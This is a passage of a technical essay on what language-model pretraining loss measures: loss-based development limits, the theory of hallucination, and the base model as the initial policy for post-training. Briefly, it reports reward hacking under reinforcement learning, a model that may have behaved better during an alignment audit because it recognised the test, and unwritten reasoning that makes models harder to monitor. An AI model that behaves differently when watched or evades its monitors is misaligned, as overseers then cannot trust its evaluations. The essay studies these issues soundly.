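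Not knowing the floor makes the conversion even harder. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but 75% if it were 0.68. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, as KIberblick notes, and accepts that close to the floor a small improvement in loss could correspond to a large jump in ability.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

The loss is measured on the base model, so it does not reflect anything that post-training adds. Kaplan (2026) makes this the main objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, also published Anthropic's loss curve. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Faisal (2026)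 explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures the loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. Fable's 0.237 therefore does not mean that it is a better predictor than Astra, with 0.761. Both companies' curves are fairly flat before 2026 and steep during it.

For ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe it, the index combines results from many benchmarks into one score with item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty. A model can get a score without taking every test. 机器之心 gives these pairs of values from Kaplan's charts:

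| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

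The same table partly supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. Among Anthropic's recent models, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 between Fable 5 and the November model, and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an unreleased model from August 2026 scored 175.8 with a loss of 0.238, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 177.4, with a worse loss of 0.243. Kaplan concludes, in a passage that Faisal quotes, that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Even the lower bound holds only if the post-training is competent, since a base model with an excellent loss may still fail to answer a request.

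Pachocki concedes that writing out intermediate steps greatly improves a model's answers but leaves the base model's perplexity unchanged. OpenAI's own loss curve therefore omits much of its models' improvement. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Data from the research group Epoch AI fit this account. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

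Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how quickly ability grows when the loss stays the same. He used 19 reasoning models with published weights, which developers released between January 2025 and July 2026 and which range from 8 billion to a trillion weights. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on text from after the models' training data ended, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

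index = c₀ + c₁ · (log-perplexity of the base model) + c₂ · (release date)

The coefficient c₂, which is the index's yearly growth among models with equal perplexity, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so growth at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the index.

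If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not carry over, especially if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then put more effort into both, and ability at fixed perplexity could grow faster than it has so far. The estimate could also be biased in the other direction, because developers of open models often train on the outputs of stronger models, which might never exist if everyone were capped. Release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over time, including post-training data, reinforcement learning and the length of the models' reasoning, so the regression cannot separate their contributions to the 6.9 points. Nineteen models are a small sample, and restricting the analysis to a single developer changed the estimate more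 than other checks did, although 52% stayed within the error bars. The estimate is still more informative than Kaplan's pairs, because it quantifies the share of progress that a base model's loss leaves out.

### Tokenizers and kinds of text

The loss per token depends on the tokenizer, so switching tokenizers can change the shape of a company's loss curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used about 200,000. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If the larger vocabulary splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected chart would therefore understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The lack of a correction would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

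The kind of text used to measure loss matters as well. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures its loss only on code, while recent models train on more code than earlier ones did, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested a version of this worry by measuring perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, using a mixture of three datasets for each. The three measures correlated strongly, and the 52% estimate hardly depended on which one he used, though correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. The results make Ord's explanation of OpenAI's curve less likely but don't rule it out, because Ivanov tested open-weight models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that its held-out dataset is small.

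A loss curve from one company that uses one dataset and corrects for the tokenizer is still a fairly good record of progress in prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity does not measure success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still correlates with perceived performance.

### Accuracy and confidence

Even on one dataset with one tokenizer, a lower loss does not always mean more correct predictions. The logarithmic score depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case in which a model chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, its confidence:

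loss = −accuracy · log(confidence) − (1 − accuracy) · log(1 − confidence)

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 60% | 0.551 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 85% | 99% | 0.699 |

The model with the lowest loss in this example is also the least accurate. Its confidence matches its accuracy, and a strictly proper score favors that match. The overconfident model incurs a loss of 4.6 nats each time it is wrong, so at that confidence it would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the calibrated model's loss. As confidence approaches 100%, the required accuracy does too.

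Veličković and colleagues also prove a theorem about copying long strings of zeros and ones. It concerns a common type of transformer that always outputs its most probable token. Suppose the model can correctly and confidently copy every initial stretch of some endless string. Changing one digit in a very long input hardly affects the model's output probabilities, so at some length it still outputs the original digit, which is now wrong. If the model gave the correct digit a probability of one in a thousand, the error adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but only 0.0007 to the average over 10,000 digits. The theorem states that for every sufficiently long initial stretch, there is a nearly identical string that the model copies incorrectly, with a loss as close as one likes to its loss on the original. If the model is certain about the original, the loss on the failed copy approaches zero.

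In tests with a small transformer and with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the losses on a string of zeros and on the same string ending in a one drew closer as the strings grew longer, while the probability of copying the final one fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier. The theorem guarantees that such failures exist but doesn't establish how common they are in ordinary text. The problem comes mostly from averaging, since the share of correctly copied digits would also approach 100% despite the error in the last digit. But a single wrong token can ruin a long program or proof.

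Veličković and colleagues tested how often choosing a model by its loss gives the wrong one in practice. They trained a transformer to detect whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so higher loss tended to go with higher accuracy, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that developers can trust the loss more on text like the training corpus than on unfamiliar tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that what reinforcement learning can add is better predicted by coverage, a measure of whether good responses are common enough for the model to find, than by the loss.

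### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone, after which the next limit would apply. According to KIberblick, one example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers can measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could stop development of a risky model early.

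The main existing alternative is a threshold on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. But a scaling law's constants hold only for one method, and better methods reach the same loss with less compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has made loss a far better indicator of ability than compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

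Kaplan nevertheless argues that companies could easily make their losses look worse once a limit depended on them. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model, such as changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second objective, or letting the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. A worse loss would hurt sales very little, because customers don't choose a product by its base model's loss, whereas a company that wants a lower capability score must either sell a worse product or lie. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Independent evaluators inside the companies, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to accept, could catch some of these tricks, for instance by checking whether a little extra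 training lowers the loss sharply.

A limit could also change how companies train. If they could not improve the base model, they would have reason to apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller one, or to move ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where the limit does not apply. Kaplan considers heavier reinforcement learning the less safe route, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments where such errors can occur. 机器之心 supports this with automated alignment audits of four Claude models that entered post-training together. Misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested,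 which may have improved its behaviour during the audit.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Kaplan accepts that this makes stronger base models harder to monitor, but replies that the models monitoring them can improve in the same way. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

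## Where predicting text differs from telling the truth or acting well

The log-likelihood rewards a model for matching its corpus and has no term for whether a statement is true, or whether a reply is useful or could hurt someone.

### Common falsehoods

Suppose that in some corpus "Cracking your knuckles causes" is followed by "arthritis" (false) 80% of the time and by "no harm" (true) 20% of the time. The table gives the expected loss on that continuation for three models.

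| Model | Probability of the false continuation | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Nearly always truthful | 0.01 | 3.686 |

The truthful model is by far the worst predictor, so training pushes the probability of the falsehood toward 80%. Sampling at a low temperature raises it further, and at τ = 0.5 the model that matches the corpus outputs "arthritis" 94% of the time. The same applies to conduct. If 30% of the replies to a type of forum question are insults, a model that matches the corpus insults the questioner 30% of the time.

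The proportions also depend on the rest of the prompt. If medical reviews are usually correct on the question, the same model will usually give the true answer when the prompt reads like a medical review. A base model can therefore have learned the true answer and still give the false one by default.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that post-training reduces errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But even training on a corpus with no false sentences would not make a base model truthful.

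### Errors from error-free text

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the original argument that predicting text well can lead a model to produce them. One of its examples is a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone's predictive text should expect "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes such sentences from scratch will nearly always write false ones, because it has no way of knowing who ate what.

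Kalai and Vempala call facts such as which sandwich someone ate arbitrary, because no rule determines them and a model can learn them only by reading them. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules a model can learn, so their argument gives no reason to expect errors on them.

Suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people, always correctly, choosing a person uniformly at random each time. A corpus of about 1,610 such statements covers about 800 of the people. Suppose also that the model has the names of the other 200 but not their birthdays. These people will be the subject of 20% of further text from the source, so a model that matches the source must give statements about them 20% of its probability. Because birthdays are arbitrary facts, it can do no better than chance on these dates, and 364 out of 365 of the dates it gives will be wrong. Its overall error rate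 is therefore 19.9%.

The developer can estimate the 20% from the corpus alone. About 320 of the 1,610 statements concern a person who appears only once, and 320/1,610 is again 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. It works because a statement picked at random from the corpus would be news to someone who had read all the others only if its subject appears once. Kalai and Vempala's bound has the same form:

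hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

Miscalibration is the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to whole statements and how often those statements appear in real text. The corrections are small if the corpus is large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

Kalai and colleagues give a more general proof, which covers every kind of error and also allows for prompts. It turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether a text is valid. The test set is half real text and half errors drawn at random. If there are |V| valid texts and |E| errors, the classifier accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

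error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with the share of real text above that threshold.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test set. If the classifier rejects valid texts, a calibrated model must give the region below the threshold as much probability as real text has there. The valid texts in that region can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

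In the birthday example there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1/1,000 and each guess about an unknown person a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects the true birthdays of the 200 unknown people, which make up 10% of the test set. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.003, or 19.7%, slightly below the model's actual error rate of 19.9%.

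The model could make fewer errors by saying less about people it doesn't know, but its loss would rise.

| Probability given to the 200 unknown people | Error rate | δ | Extra loss per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0.43 nats |
| 0% | 0% | 0.20 | infinite |

Pretraining therefore discourages caution. Kalai and colleagues show that the calibration error δ equals the magnitude of the loss's slope as the probabilities above the threshold are scaled together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss, and training should find it if the network is flexible enough. Adding "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model gives that reply only about as often as it appears in the corpus.

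For arbitrary facts with prompts, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a corpus of N examples. If 20% of the examples concern a fact that appears only once in the corpus and the model is calibrated, the bound is below zero, and so uninformative, at N = 10,000, but it is about 18% at N = 100 million.

Experiments so far agree with the theory. In simulations from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that real models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their pretraining data.

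### Memory, discovery and abstention

The theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications are mentioned many times on the web, so few should appear only once in the training data. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has seen every true fact and may treat everything else as false. If its memory is too small to store the facts perfectly, it minimises log loss by giving all the facts and some falsehoods the same high confidence. Forgetting some facts instead would result in a higher loss. To recall every fact and accept only a share ε of the falsehoods, a model needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits for an ε of 1% and 20 bits for one in a million. Guo and Li saw the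 same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on the ISBN numbers of real books. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) adds that the general rules a model learns use up part of the same memory.

This is a good reason to let models look facts up. In retrieval, a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, so the weights don't have to store every fact. Retrieval doesn't remove the errors, though. *SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in up to 33% of cases. The retrieved documents may be on the right topic but lack the answer, or they may contradict each other.

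Another objection is to the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where known results make some conjectures far more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that under the original assumption a model could discover practically nothing. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements whose chance of being true lies between two limits, α and β. A model then makes between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries for each false statement it produces from the frontier. If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per error. In experiments on materials and gene regulation, models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A model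 can therefore guess better when some unseen statements are more plausible than others, but it still makes errors when it goes beyond its training data.

The bounds also allow a model to avoid errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. But not every kind of miscalibration prevents hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under nearly the same assumptions any model that gives probability to statements outside its corpus will very probably hallucinate, however large the corpus. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study the trade-off between avoiding hallucination and breadth, in which a model that never produces an invalid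 text fails to produce many valid ones.

Abstention also doesn't improve the model's knowledge. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that when a model is wrong about the world, abstaining can suppress wrong answers without supplying right ones.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this has only partly worked because developers choose models and methods by their accuracy. A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

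One experiment tested the effect of accuracy scores on four leading models from late 2025. As a simple safeguard, each model answered a factual question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But it raised GPT-5's result from 0.05 to 0.28 on a score that subtracts a point for every wrong answer. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but not how much of the remaining guessing they have caused.

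They propose to fix this by putting the scoring rule in the prompt. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The four models did abstain more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points they all scored worse than a model that never answers.

Smaller open models responded even less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The abstention rate depended on the wording and hardly at all on the threshold, so a high rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its own uncertainty.

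### Compounding errors

A different argument against next-token models concerns the length of their outputs. If every token has an independent 0.001 chance of being an error, a text of 1,000 tokens contains at least one error with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

At 10,000 tokens the probability is 99.995%. On this view, long outputs are almost bound to fail.

The arithmetic is right, but errors are not independent and tend to cluster in difficult passages and questions. An average rate of 0.001 means one error per 1,000 tokens, but if one 1,000-token text in ten contains ten errors and the others contain none, only 10% of texts are affected. Models can also correct their own errors. If a model corrects nine errors in ten, and the rest are still independent, the share of 1,000-token texts with an error falls from 63% to 9.5%.

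One error can also make later errors more likely. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from real text, but in generation it predicts from its own output. An error can therefore leave it with a prefix unlike anything in the corpus, where it is more likely to err again. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In the worst case, a mistake at any of H generation steps makes every later step wrong too, so the expected number of errors can grow with the square of H.

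Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that log loss gives better protection than this worst case suggests. Behaviour cloning means learning to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, and pretraining does the same with text. Suppose a learner has n recorded sequences and picks the policy with the lowest log loss from a set Π that includes the expert's policy. Except with a small probability q,

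D²(copy, expert) ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/q) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares whole sequences, yet their length does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 100,000 recordings and q = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0004, whether a sequence has ten steps or ten thousand.

This is because the log loss of a sequence is the sum of the losses at each step. A policy that fits long sequences well must therefore make fewer errors per step than one that fits short sequences equally well. The theorem undermines the assumption that the error rate stays at 0.001 per token however long the training sequences are.

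The bound doesn't give a useful guarantee for an actual language model. For 405 billion weights of two bytes each, log|Π| is about 4.5 trillion. Even with 15 billion training texts of 1,000 tokens, the bound would be about 600, while D² can never exceed 2. Foster and colleagues' length-independent analysis also assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, which human writers don't do. The analysis does show that length alone does not guarantee that a model trained with log loss will fail.

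### Planning failures hidden by true prefixes

Training on true prefixes can also prevent a model from learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* with a path-finding task that looks trivial. Several paths lead from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to output the nodes from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because every later node has just one onward link. The solution is to trace the links back from the goal.

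During training, however, the prefix already contains the correct first node, so the model can predict the rest by following links. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first node contributes to the loss, and the signal from that node is too weak to teach the model to search backward.

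A fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, did no better than picking a path at random. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this happened even with two paths of length five. The failure barely shows in the average loss. With two paths, a model that guesses the first of five answer tokens and gets the other four right when given the correct preceding tokens has a mean loss of 0.14 nats and predicts 90% of tokens correctly, but it reaches the goal only half the time.

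Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this explanation by removing the correct answer from the model's input during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. The results support their explanation, though the change only sometimes solved the task.

The likelihood objective has the right optimum here, since a model that always chose the right first node would have a loss of zero. The model fails because gradient descent has difficulty finding that solution.

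Multi-token prediction, a change to pretraining that researchers at Meta tested in 2024 and DeepSeek used for its V3 model, may help. It trains the network to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. On the path-finding task, the network would have to predict later nodes without seeing the first, so following links from one node to the next would no longer be enough. The node just before the goal should be an easier place to start because it is only one step back from the goal, provided the network's predictions reach that far.

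In 2025, groups at Microsoft and Nvidia also tried reinforcement learning on ordinary pretraining text. The model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token. In Microsoft's version it earns a reward if the prediction is right, and in Nvidia's it earns one if the reasoning made the actual next token more probable. This could teach a model to look ahead, but the target is still the text in the corpus, so the model still earns more reward for predicting a common falsehood than for predicting a truth that rarely appears there.

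Reasoning models weaken the objection further, because they can write out a search before answering. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and found the single D. Reinforcement learning on final answers also removes the reward for following the wrong path correctly, but it needs some successes to reward. A random guess succeeds half the time with two paths, but only once in a thousand attempts with a thousand paths. By 2026, as Uzunoglu and colleagues note, frontier models had contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and to a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. Systems that begin with next-token pretraining can therefore carry out long plans, although these results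 don't show how much of that ability comes from pretraining.

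## The pretrained model as the initial policy

A base model becomes a policy, without any change to the network, when someone uses its probabilities to choose responses. A probability of 0.01 for a token, which in pretraining is a forecast that real text continues that way once in a hundred cases, becomes the rate at which the model produces that token when it samples text. Post-training starts from this policy and adjusts it.

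### One action or many

Researchers describe the policy in two ways. In the one-step view, the prompt x is the state, meaning the situation the policy acts in, and the whole response y is a single action. In the many-step view, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. In both views, the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

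The one-step view is convenient for quantities defined on complete responses, such as a reward model's score or the KL divergence between two models' answers, but it doesn't show which part of a response led to the reward. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time if its first line sets up an equation and 10% of the time otherwise, and that it sets one up in 40% of its attempts. Its overall success rate is 30%. In the many-step view, setting up the equation is worth 0.30 more than the average opening (0.60 − 0.30), even in an attempt that fails because of a later mistake. The many-step view also suits agents, whose next state may include a program's output or a user's reply.

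Real systems mix the one-step and token-by-token views. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in the one-step setting of ordinary RLHF but calculated the KL penalty at every token. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with a method closer to the one-step view (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model writes 16 responses to the same question, and each response's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and four of the 16 are right, each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

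### Initial, reference and sampling policies

One training run can use up to three earlier versions of a model. The initial policy provides the starting weights. The reference policy is the model that the KL penalty measures distance from. The sampling policy is the recent copy that generated the current batch of responses. Generating text is slow, so developers usually make several updates from one batch, and the trained model moves away from the copy that generated it. To correct for this, the training formula uses a ratio, the current model's probability for a response divided by the sampling policy's. If the sampling policy gave a response a probability of 0.02 and the current model gives it 0.03, the ratio is 1.5.

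| Role | InstructGPT (2022) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no fine-tuning |
| Reference policy | The same fine-tuned model throughout | The latest policy, renewed every 400 steps |
| Sampling policy | A recent copy of the model in training | A copy up to 15 updates old |

InstructGPT used the same fine-tuned version of GPT-3 as both the initial policy and the reference for reinforcement learning, so the two roles are easy to confuse. The original GPT-3 filled neither role, but OpenAI kept some of its influence by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the model for still giving high probability to pretraining text.

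DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model explored. In the last 400 of the run's 10,400 steps, the penalty measured distance from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps, so it no longer kept the policy near the base model. The model generated 8,192 responses at a time, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches with one update each, so the policy had already been updated 15 times since generating the responses when it reached the last batch.

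### Starting weights without a penalty

Setting β to zero removes the reference policy from the objective, but the initial policy still matters because many policies can earn the highest possible reward, and the starting point helps determine which of them training reaches.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. A and B are right and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. Their starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. Any policy that never produces C is optimal. If each response has its own score, gradient ascent on the average reward changes that score at a rate of

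π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

so A's score at first rises ten times as fast as B's. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, A has a probability of 0.986 and B only 0.004, although the reward treats them alike. Swapping their starting probabilities would swap the result.

The initial policy also generates the first responses that training can reward. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If each response has a 15.6% chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, nearly every group would contain only failures, so its rewards would all be equal and the model would learn nothing from it. How far this limits later training depends on coverage, which the next section discusses.

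### Prompting and supervised fine-tuning

Prompting changes a base model's behaviour without changing its weights. In probability terms, the prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing:

π(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) · p(y|c, x)

Here c is a possible source, such as a forum post or a medical review. To predict mixed text well, a network has to behave roughly as if it computed this sum, even if it doesn't do so explicitly. In the earlier example, "arthritis" (false) followed "Cracking your knuckles causes" 80% of the time. That would happen if 90% of such sentences came from forum posts that are wrong 88% of the time, and 10% came from medical reviews that are wrong 8% of the time. If adding a journal's name and an abstract to the prompt raises the probability of a medical review to 90%, the probability of the false continuation falls to 0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.08, or 16%.

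*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers made rudimentary assistants by giving a base model text laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and letting it write the assistant's next turn. One such prompt included 14 earlier conversations in which the assistant was helpful. A carefully written prompt can close part of the gap between a base model and one fine-tuned to follow instructions. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but to those of GPT-3 with such a prompt only 71% of the time.

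Supervised fine-tuning updates the model's weights by maximum likelihood again, this time on a much narrower distribution of responses chosen as demonstrations. This lowers the forward KL from the demonstrations to the policy. With unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, the best policy would match whoever wrote the demonstrations, regardless of the base model. In practice the examples are few and training is short, so much of the base model remains.

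Suppose fine-tuning only reweighted the sources in the knuckle example by Bayes' rule. A true answer has a probability of 0.92 in a medical review and 0.12 in a forum post, so each true answer would multiply the odds in favour of medical reviews by 7.7. Three true answers to similar questions would raise the probability of medical reviews from 10% to 98%, which would explain why a handful of examples can change behaviour so much. But reweighting alone could never push the error rate below 8%, the rate in the most reliable source, whereas maximum-likelihood training on demonstrations without errors can. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuning selects among existing behaviours or adds new ones.

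### Does fine-tuning select or teach?

The 2023 LIMA paper supported its superficial alignment hypothesis by fine-tuning a model well with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), other researchers have since adapted base models to hard tasks by changing only a few of their weights, or by using well-designed prompts and changing none.

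A second kind of evidence comes from comparing the token probabilities of a base model and its fine-tuned version at each position in a response. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues as finding that fine-tuning mainly shifts tokens that carry style and leaves most of the meaning unchanged. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a count of changed tokens doesn't measure how much each change affects the rest of the response. If the first word of a reply changes from "Sure" to "Sorry", the base model might also have predicted every later token after "Sorry", but the user gets a refusal instead of an answer.

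Later studies distinguish learning the form of an answer from improving at reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that formatting and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) extends this distinction to reinforcement learning. In its experiments on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a little fine-tuning on structure alone was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

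Fine-tuning seems to teach models some new abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* cites a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. But it also cites Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data.

Fine-tuning on facts that the base model doesn't know can do harm, because the model may learn the habit of stating things it doesn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the demonstrations for Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B to keep only claims that the base model could recall consistently. Of the methods they compared, this one improved factual accuracy the most, and it also improved the models' refusals on a test of unknown facts.

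Post-training can also make models worse at predicting people's behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on this task. The base models did better in almost every direct comparison, and the gap grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. An aligned model may therefore be the worse starting point for a researcher who wants to simulate people.

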